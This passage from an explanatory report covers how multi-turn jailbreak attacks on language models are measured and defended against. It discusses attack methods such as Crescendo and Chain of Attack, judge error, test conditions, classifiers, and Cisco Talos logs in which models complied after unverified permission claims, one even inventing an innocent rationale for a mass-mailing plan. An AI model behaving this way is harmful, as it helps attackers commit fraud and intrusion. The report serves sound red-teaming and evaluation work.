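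Developers also choose which tests to run and how to describe them. Six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated its alignment section, partly to clarify which tests it had built after training the model. The timing matters because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on problems that resemble existing tests. OpenAI also warned in the update that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

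### What can pass for a difference between versions

A product can become more or less strict while the model stays the same. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. The product kept the name Fable 5, so someone who asked it the same biology questions in July and September might have concluded that the model itself had become less cautious.

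When the safeguards pass a question to another model, a tester has to decide whether to count that model's reply toward the original model's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers handled this differently with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis counted the weaker model's replies toward Fable's score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those replies and one that treated every refusal as a failure. On a third test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 sometimes switched to Claude Opus 4.8 mid-task and recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who saved only the replies would have missed it.

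Those tests measured ability, but jailbreak tests have the same problem. If Fable's classifier intercepts a harmful request and Opus 4.8 responds instead, a careless tester will attribute the answer or refusal to Fable 5. The result is informative about the product, but it doesn't show how the Fable model would have replied.

Developers can also change a model without clearly renaming it. Over about a year, Google offered a series of Gemini Pro versions through different endpoints, the addresses that programs use to reach a model. Kowal and colleagues found that compliance with harmful persuasion requests varied greatly from one version to the next, including between versions of Gemini 2.5, with no overall trend towards refusal. Some of the endpoints no longer exist, so nobody can repeat the tests on them. If a study gives only the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro", it could have tested any of several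 models.

A model's settings can affect its resistance as much as its version does. Under the same testing procedure, the success rate of Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 points lower with reasoning on than with it off. That gap was more than twice as large as the biggest difference between successive versions in the study. Cisco argues that developers should publish how such settings affect safety, which would be useful because a business may switch reasoning off to make replies faster or cheaper. But the Claude and GPT results in the persuasion test show that reasoning doesn't always have the same effect. Comparing an old model with reasoning off to a new one with reasoning on can't separate the effect of the version from the effect of reasoning.

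The tester's account may affect the result too. OpenAI takes a more conservative approach with Astra for accounts it assesses as higher risk. A red-teamer who has spent weeks attacking one version could easily have an account in that category by the time the next version appears. The new version would then look stricter to the red-teamer than to everyone else.

A changed set of tests can create an apparent trend or hide a real one. Before releasing Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new kinds of attack. This is good practice, but it means that scores on Sonnet 5's card aren't comparable with those on earlier models' cards. A fair comparison would require running both models on the updated tests.

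Changing the judge can have an even larger effect. Song and colleagues also ran CoSafe, an older collection of three-turn conversations, on GPT-5. The attack success rate was 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o mini. A study that used GPT-4o mini to judge an older model and Llama Guard to judge GPT-5 could have reported that GPT-5's guardrails were nearly perfect, even if they had improved little or not at all.

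Using the same judge throughout doesn't completely remove the problem, because its errors can differ between models. In the comparison with human ratings, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 56% of the harmless replies from Qwen3 and none of those from GPT-4.1 mini. Two versions of one model will usually be more alike than those two models, but a judge may still mistake a refusal for compliance if the new version explains the subject at length where the old one just declined.

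Attacks also go out of date. People or programs produced many of the conversations in test collections by adjusting the wording until it worked on a particular model. When a tester replays these conversations on a newer model, some will fail only because their wording was tailored to a different one. For example, the 537 conversations in MHJ, which human red-teamers held with earlier models, succeeded 40.2% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and 8.7% on GPT-5, with Llama Guard as the judge. Song and colleagues then built 880 new conversations, adjusting them to work on OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b. These succeeded 32.4% of the time on GPT-5.

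GPT-5 may well be more resistant than GPT-4.1 mini, since its rate on the MHJ conversations was also lower under the GPT-based judge (42.2%, against 70.1%). But the 8.7% figure greatly understated what a fresh attack could achieve. The two sets also covered different requests, so some of the increase to 32.4% may reflect easier targets. Under the GPT-based judge, the success rate rose less between the old conversations and the new ones, from 42.2% to 54.9%.

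Two tests of GPT-5.2 show how much these choices can matter even for a single version. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports a 4.3% success rate for plain requests, almost the same as Cisco's single-message rate of 4.7%. But Promptfoo's multi-turn attacks succeeded 78.5% of the time, and Cisco's 23.5%. The two companies used different attacks and scored them separately, and the resulting 55-point gap is larger than the change between any two successive versions in Cisco's test.

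## Testing for nudging and acting on the results

Promptfoo and Cisco nearly agreed on how often GPT-5.2's guardrails fail against a single request, but their failure rates for conversations differed by 55 percentage points. A red team that sends only explicit requests covers just the single-request case. It tests whether a model recognises restricted content when a user names it, but a model that does so reliably can still produce the same content when nobody names it.

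In Cisco's test, 2.2% of single-message attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked, the lowest rate of any model, compared with 11.2% of multi-turn attacks. A team that had seen only the single-message result would have had little reason to look for the multi-turn weakness. Amazon's models were more vulnerable to single messages than to multi-turn attacks, so red teams need to run both kinds of test.

Many standard test sets don't include conversations. Cisco's review mentions HarmBench, a widely used set of 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, which has more than 43,000 prompts. Both score one reply to one prompt. The EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework call for adversarial testing but don't specify whether testers should hold a conversation with the model.

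### The conditions of the test

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining, before a test starts, what counts as success, which harmful requests the test should represent, and the conditions under which the attacker works. These definitions determine what the attack success rate estimates. A definition can be exact but useless, as in their example of a test that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe.

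For conversations, the conditions include the maximum number of turns, the number of retries per turn, whether the tester can restart, and the number of attempts per goal. Zhang and colleagues show how much these conditions and the choice of judge matter. Chain of Attack, one of the methods they tested, plans a series of questions that move closer to the goal. These are its success rates on GPT-5, next to those of Crescendo and X-Teaming.

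| Conditions | Chain of Attack | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 exchanges, method's own judge | 81.1% | 24.1% | 56.6% |
| Up to 10 exchanges, method's own judge | 45.9% | 24.8% | 31.8% |
| Up to 50 exchanges, three judges must agree | 20.8% | 19.0% | 37.7% |
| Up to 10 exchanges, three judges must agree | 11.3% | 18.3% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo in the first row but is the weakest of the three in the last row, even though both rows use the same model and harmful goals.

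A tester who abandons a conversation and starts again has made two attempts, even if only the second appears in the write-up. Deleting a refused message and rewording it, as Crescendo does, also counts as an extra attempt. Both tactics are fair if the product allows them. Many chat apps let users edit earlier messages, but a customer-service assistant may not, and a test that relies on editing would overstate the risk there.

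An attack's success also depends on what information the attacker has. Many automated attackers get a score after each reply for how close they are to the goal, and use it to revise the next message. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how much X-Teaming depends on these scores. They reworded GPT-4o's replies to look more harmful to the judge that scores them, while keeping the meaning. Rewording only the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) also give their automated attacker scores, but acknowledge that a real attacker would not ordinarily have them.

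A report should also state whether the tester could distinguish the model's refusals from a filter's blocks. Someone who knows that a filter stopped the reply can focus only on getting past the filter, as Mindgard's tester did with Grok.

Ulurmak and Kurban call for testers to set a limit on attempts in advance and to tie tests to an exact model version. Without a limit, a team can keep trying until something works and then report the success. Testers also need a rule for crashed runs. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026) ran an automated Crescendo attack on a small Llama model with 200 harmful goals and reported 149 successes, or 74.5%. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacking program's prompt grew too long. Every run that finished succeeded, so the 74.5% reflects the software's limits more than the model's resistance.

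### One bad reply or a finished task

Shen and colleagues measure an attack's success in two ways, by whether the model wrote something it shouldn't have and by whether the user now has everything the harmful task requires. They attacked six models with seven harmful goals each, for 42 combinations, and scored the results against a checklist. Its critical items cover whether the answer is complete, uses real values and gives concrete steps.

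Between 97.6% and 100% of the attacks succeeded when the answer had to meet only one critical item, and 66.7% to 78.6% (28 to 33 of the 42 combinations) succeeded when it had to meet all of them. Both rates are high, partly because the team tested the models without extra filters. But up to a third of the attacks that passed the lenient test did not produce a complete answer.

A panel of AI models scored the answers, with one acting as grader, one as critic and one as defender before they voted. The debate may reduce the bias of a single judge, but none of the models can test the instructions, so even the strict rate measures only how often answers look complete and realistic to other models.

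A test for nudging should apply its checklist to the whole conversation. Suppose the list for the cinema assistant contains the murderer, the motive and the final twist. The assistant reveals the motive in its fourth reply, the twist in its seventh and the murderer in its ninth. A judge that requires a single reply to give away the whole ending would record no success, even though the user now knows all of it.

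Content that the model volunteers needs a separate record, because a judge with a fixed goal can miss it. If a tester is trying to get a recipe for one drug and the model offers a recipe for another, a judge that checks only for the first drug will score the attempt as a failure. Testers can record the first turn in which the user names the restricted content and the first turn in which the model does. In Mindgard's conversation with Claude, the model named weapons first, and the tester then chose that option from a menu. Recording the choice as well would show readers how far the claim that "nobody asked for it" is true.

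### Judge errors over a long conversation

Automated judges can miss many successful jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the methods paper for FAR.AI's leaderboard of jailbreaking costs, compares its judge with human labels on 600 examples. The judge missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks overall, 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. It wrongly flagged 4.6% of safe replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 3% of those from every other model.

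If a study publishes these error rates, readers can correct its result. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported rate R gives the true rate:

α = (R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the reported success rate is 20%, the false-alarm rate is 3% and the judge detects 76.4% of true successes, the true success rate is about 23%. For biology, where the judge detects only 67%, the same reported and false-alarm rates give a true rate of about 27%. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same in the new test as on the labelled examples.

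False alarms become more serious when a judge scores every reply in a conversation and one flagged reply counts as a success. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten replies is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

A model that never produced restricted content would therefore appear to fail in about a quarter of ten-turn conversations. Real errors are probably not independent, so the effect may be smaller, but it is large enough to make a model look vulnerable to nudging when it is not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises the same concern about attacks that generate many candidate replies, since a new method may appear stronger only because it gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

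A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still give a misleading comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks succeed exactly half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend publishing the judge's performance separately for each model and each attack method, which is still unusual. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), researchers commonly validate their own judge on their own data, and the common judges define success differently.

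In a small test, people can check every success and a random sample of the failures by hand. *AI Security Leaderboard* adds a useful step, in which the team relabelled every example where the judge and the human label disagreed, without looking at the earlier labels.

### A matched design

Suppose a direct request for restricted content succeeds 2% of the time and a ten-turn nudging conversation succeeds 25% of the time. The conversation gives the model ten chances to fail, and ten independent direct requests would succeed at least once about 18% of the time. Only about 7 of the 25 percentage points can then be credited to the nudging, even though the conversation's success rate is more than twelve times that of a single request.

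A red team should measure the 18%, not just calculate it. If the same few requests account for all the successes, the real figure could be as low as 2%, and nudging would account for a 23-percentage-point increase. The comparison also puts nudging at a disadvantage, because the first few messages of a gradual conversation don't ask for anything restricted and so aren't really attempts. If nudging still succeeds more often than ten direct requests, the number of replies can't be the reason.

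Two more conditions would help explain any difference. All four use the same goals, model version, settings and judge.

| Condition | What the tester sends | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ten explicit requests, each in a new conversation | What repetition achieves without nudging |
| Nudging | One ten-turn conversation | The full effect |
| Long but harmless | Nine turns on an unrelated subject, then the explicit request | Whether length alone weakens the guardrails |
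| Last message only | The final nudging message in a new conversation | Whether the earlier turns were necessary |

The judge must also score the same number of replies in each condition. If it scores ten replies in the direct condition but only the final one in the nudging condition, its false alarms will inflate the apparent success rate of direct requests more than that of nudging.

Testers should keep temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, the same throughout and report it. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised it on an older Llama model, the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries kept rising. The added randomness gave many requests that had never worked a small chance of working, which was often enough for at least one success in 49 tries.

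The matched design needs a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 18% and 25%, a team would need about 590 nudging conversations and 590 sets of ten direct requests. Detecting the misleading difference between 2% and 25% would take only about 30 of each. The smaller sample may be one reason unmatched comparisons are so common.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a single example of bad behaviour can be valuable as proof that it is possible. A developer who wants to fix a specific failure may need only the transcript, not a measured effect. The matched design is for testing claims that nudging works better than asking, or that one model resists nudging better than another.

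### People and programs as testers

A human tester can change the goal during a conversation. Mindgard's tester followed up on what Claude offered rather than seeking information about a particular explosive from the start. Most automated attackers start with a fixed goal and score their progress towards it, so they could easily treat an unexpected offer as a detour. A person can also notice that a model's reasoning has become confused, or that a reply contains something harmful that isn't on a checklist.

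Programs are better than people at repetition. Cisco's comparison used almost 7,000 multi-turn attacks, and few teams could hold that many conversations by hand. A program can also replay a conversation hundreds of times with one message removed, a control that the Claude conversation lacked. It can run the same test on every new version of a model.

It makes sense to let people look for new kinds of failure and then use programs to measure how often each one occurs. Human testing also needs a measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues divided the number of serious vulnerabilities by the number of queries, counting only queries from testers whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Including ordinary questions from people who weren't really attacking the system would have made it look stronger.

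### What attackers type

The share of this effort that should go to nudging depends partly on what attackers do. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's threat intelligence group, analyses prompt logs from people who used AI for hacking, fraud and spam. The logs came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

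Cisco Talos found that users usually got the model to comply just by claiming to have permission. They said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, or that the work was for a bug bounty or a hacking competition, and the model often accepted this without proof. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated tricks for disguising requests.

One operator wanted to email tens of millions of addresses, including a list of another company's customers. The model first objected, calling the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the operator's own site. The model withdrew its objection and came up with its own innocent explanation for the lists' names. This closely resembles the self-justification that Yong and Bach found in reasoning models.

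The models sometimes resisted. In one conversation, someone who wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic described it as a test of a home network. The model objected more and more strongly as the real purpose became clear, but by then it had written the basic tool. A test that records only whether the model eventually refuses would count that conversation as a success for the guardrails. Testers should also record what the model provided before it refused.

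Some of the tactics do count as nudging. Attackers split harmful jobs into small tasks across several sessions and files, so no single request revealed the purpose. One group automated this with a toolkit called Hephaestus, which divided a break-in among more than a dozen specialised agents and described each step in neutral words. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that the models refused. The weakness is the same as with the projectionist's running order, because every request looks like ordinary work.

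These logs are not a representative sample, because they come from people careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use other methods. The study gives no overall counts, and in some cases Cisco Talos couldn't tell a criminal from a legitimate security tester. All the cases involve computer crime or fraud, so they don't show how someone would seek help with a biological weapon.

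Judging by these logs, a cybersecurity red team with little time should first test unverified claims of permission, which are easy to make and evidently common, and then harmful jobs split into ordinary tasks. Long conversations built on flattery or stories deserve less time, because there is little sign that attackers need them. They deserve much more time in tests for biological weapons, where a single success could do far more damage and an attacker might be willing to spend weeks on it.

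Some attackers wrote their claims of permission into the model's memory or instruction files, where the claims affected every later session. Tests that always start with an empty memory would miss this. Stronger guardrails may just send attackers to other models. When one model refused to look for flaws in an app, the user switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

### Classifiers that cover the whole exchange

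If a test finds that a model fails only in conversation, the most direct remedy is a classifier that checks the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that does this with few false positives, since the final system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. Gong and colleagues list other designs that use the conversation history, including one that keeps a running total of risk across turns.

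Results can be much worse when a detector covers only the user's side. Sheta and colleagues tested one called GradSafe, which was designed for single prompts. It pairs the user's text with a short agreement such as "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that agreement more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients. The detector's score for a text x is

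S(x) = cos(∇L(x, "Sure"), g),

where L measures how unlikely the model finds the agreement, ∇L is its gradient for the parameters most relevant to safety, and g is the average gradient for a set of known unsafe prompts. The closer the two directions are, the higher the score.

To apply this to conversations, the team scored the user's messages one at a time, in overlapping groups or all together. When there were several scores, the conversation got the highest. The attacks were the 537 human-written conversations in MHJ and the 149 successful Crescendo runs. The table gives the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

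| Attacks and target model | Harmless conversations | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Written by people, Llama 3.1 8B | Real | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Automated Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | Real | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Written by people, Qwen2.5 7B | Real | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looked almost perfect when the harmless conversations were polished chats that another AI had written about cooking, travel and similar subjects. It was much less accurate when they were replaced with 2,000 real harmless conversations. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats wrongly flagged 90.9% of the real ones, which would make the product unusable.

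Resetting the threshold has limited benefit. When the team allowed false positives on 10% of real conversations, the best version caught 51% of the attacks written by people. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about one in 200 flagged conversations would be an attack.

Part of the drop may come from the data. The synthetic chats were shorter than the attacks, which made them easier to tell apart, and some real conversations counted as harmless contained jailbreak attempts. Neither problem explains why, on the Crescendo test, the detector usually gave successful attacks lower scores than ordinary conversations when it combined several messages. The user's messages in those attacks were calm and neutral, and the harmful content appeared in the model's replies, which the detector didn't process.

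More context also made the detector less accurate on Llama, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. On Qwen, using all the messages worked slightly better than using one. Developers therefore can't assume that a detector that accepts long conversations will handle them well, or that settings from one model will suit another. This detector would have looked moderately useful if it had been tested only against human-written attacks, so developers should also test against automated ones.

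### Training, and judging the reply

Developers can also train the model itself on multi-turn conversations. In tests by Song and colleagues, defences designed for conversations greatly reduced the success of attacks. Shen and colleagues note that the teams behind X-Teaming and a similar method turned their attacks into safety training sets. Developers who use such a set should test the trained model with attacks from a different source, since it may have learned only to recognise the style of one attack program. They should also test it on long harmless conversations, because a model could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything.

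Another approach is to train the model to judge its own reply instead of the user's request. OpenAI adopted this with GPT-5 and calls it safe completion. The model answers as much as it safely can and offers an alternative for the rest. In principle, this helps against nudging because the model can catch a harmful reply even when the request looks innocent.

The weakness is that the model has to recognise the harm in its own text. Wang, Sycara and Xie found in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* that a model can decline the question and still include harmful information in its "safe" alternative. The cinema assistant would make a similar mistake if it refused to name the murderer but listed everyone who was innocent. A judge that checks only whether the model answered the question would count either reply as a refusal, which is another reason to record volunteered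 content separately. A convincing innocent purpose, repeated over several turns, can also make the model more likely to treat its reply as safe.

A separate classifier that checks the reply can catch some of these mistakes, since it doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. But if it also processes the conversation, its input includes the user's cover story, so developers should test it with false claims of permission as well as openly harmful conversations.

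Gong and colleagues propose their rewording of replies as a defence, because it gives automated attackers misleading scores. It reduced the success of all seven attack methods they tried on GPT-4o. It should do little against someone who reads the replies and decides what to ask next, as most people who nudge a chatbot do. It would also make outside testing harder, because it could mislead an independent tester's judge in the same way.

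A safeguard that combines evidence from several conversations, but only within one account, will miss part of any job that an attacker spreads over several accounts. Axios reports that Cisco Talos found attackers who appeared to be using stolen business accounts.

### Reporting a failure to the developer

A developer's staff need enough information to reproduce the failure and judge its severity. For the cinema assistant, a usable report might contain the following.

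| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Chat assistant on the cinema's website, exact model version, 3 October |
| Settings | Ordinary account, empty memory, reasoning on |
| Limits | At most ten turns, two rewordings per turn, no restarts |
| Feedback to the tester | Replies and refusals only, no scores or filter signals |
| Attempts | 40 conversations, of which 6 succeeded, 33 failed and 1 crashed |
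| Comparison | 40 sets of ten explicit requests, 2 with at least one success |
| Judge | Two people, who agreed on 38 of the 39 finished conversations |
| Who named the ending first | The assistant in 4 successes, the tester in 2 |
| Accuracy | The true ending in 5 successes, an invented one in 1 |
| Harm | No published review had revealed the ending |

The tester should attach the full transcripts to the report, including deleted messages and regenerated replies. If they contain dangerous material, the tester should send them privately and publish only a general description of the conversation and the results. These numbers are too small to prove that nudging worked better than asking directly, but the developer could reproduce the failure and start looking for its cause.

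The logs that Cisco Talos studied include an example of good practice. Someone who appeared to be a legitimate researcher told the AI to save every request and response, and to confirm each finding with one more test before reporting it. This produced more than 40 findings, each with its own evidence and a draft report.

Other people in the logs used AI to produce reports they probably couldn't explain. Cisco Talos expects such reports to have little value and warns that they are becoming a burden on bug bounty programmes. That burden may make it harder for a careful tester to get attention, particularly when the evidence is a long conversation.

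Developers' responses vary widely, from Google's stronger guardrails after the toxicity results to the automated message that Mindgard received from Anthropic.

Jailbreaks are difficult to handle partly because they don't fit the usual process for software flaws. A programmer can often patch a flaw and confirm that the patch works. But a model that fails in 15% of conversations may still fail in 5% after more training, and the developer has to decide whether that is good enough. Gleave complains that developers make such decisions alone, with no guarantee that they will act. His complaint applies especially to nudging, because it is easy to dispute how serious a failure in a long conversation is.
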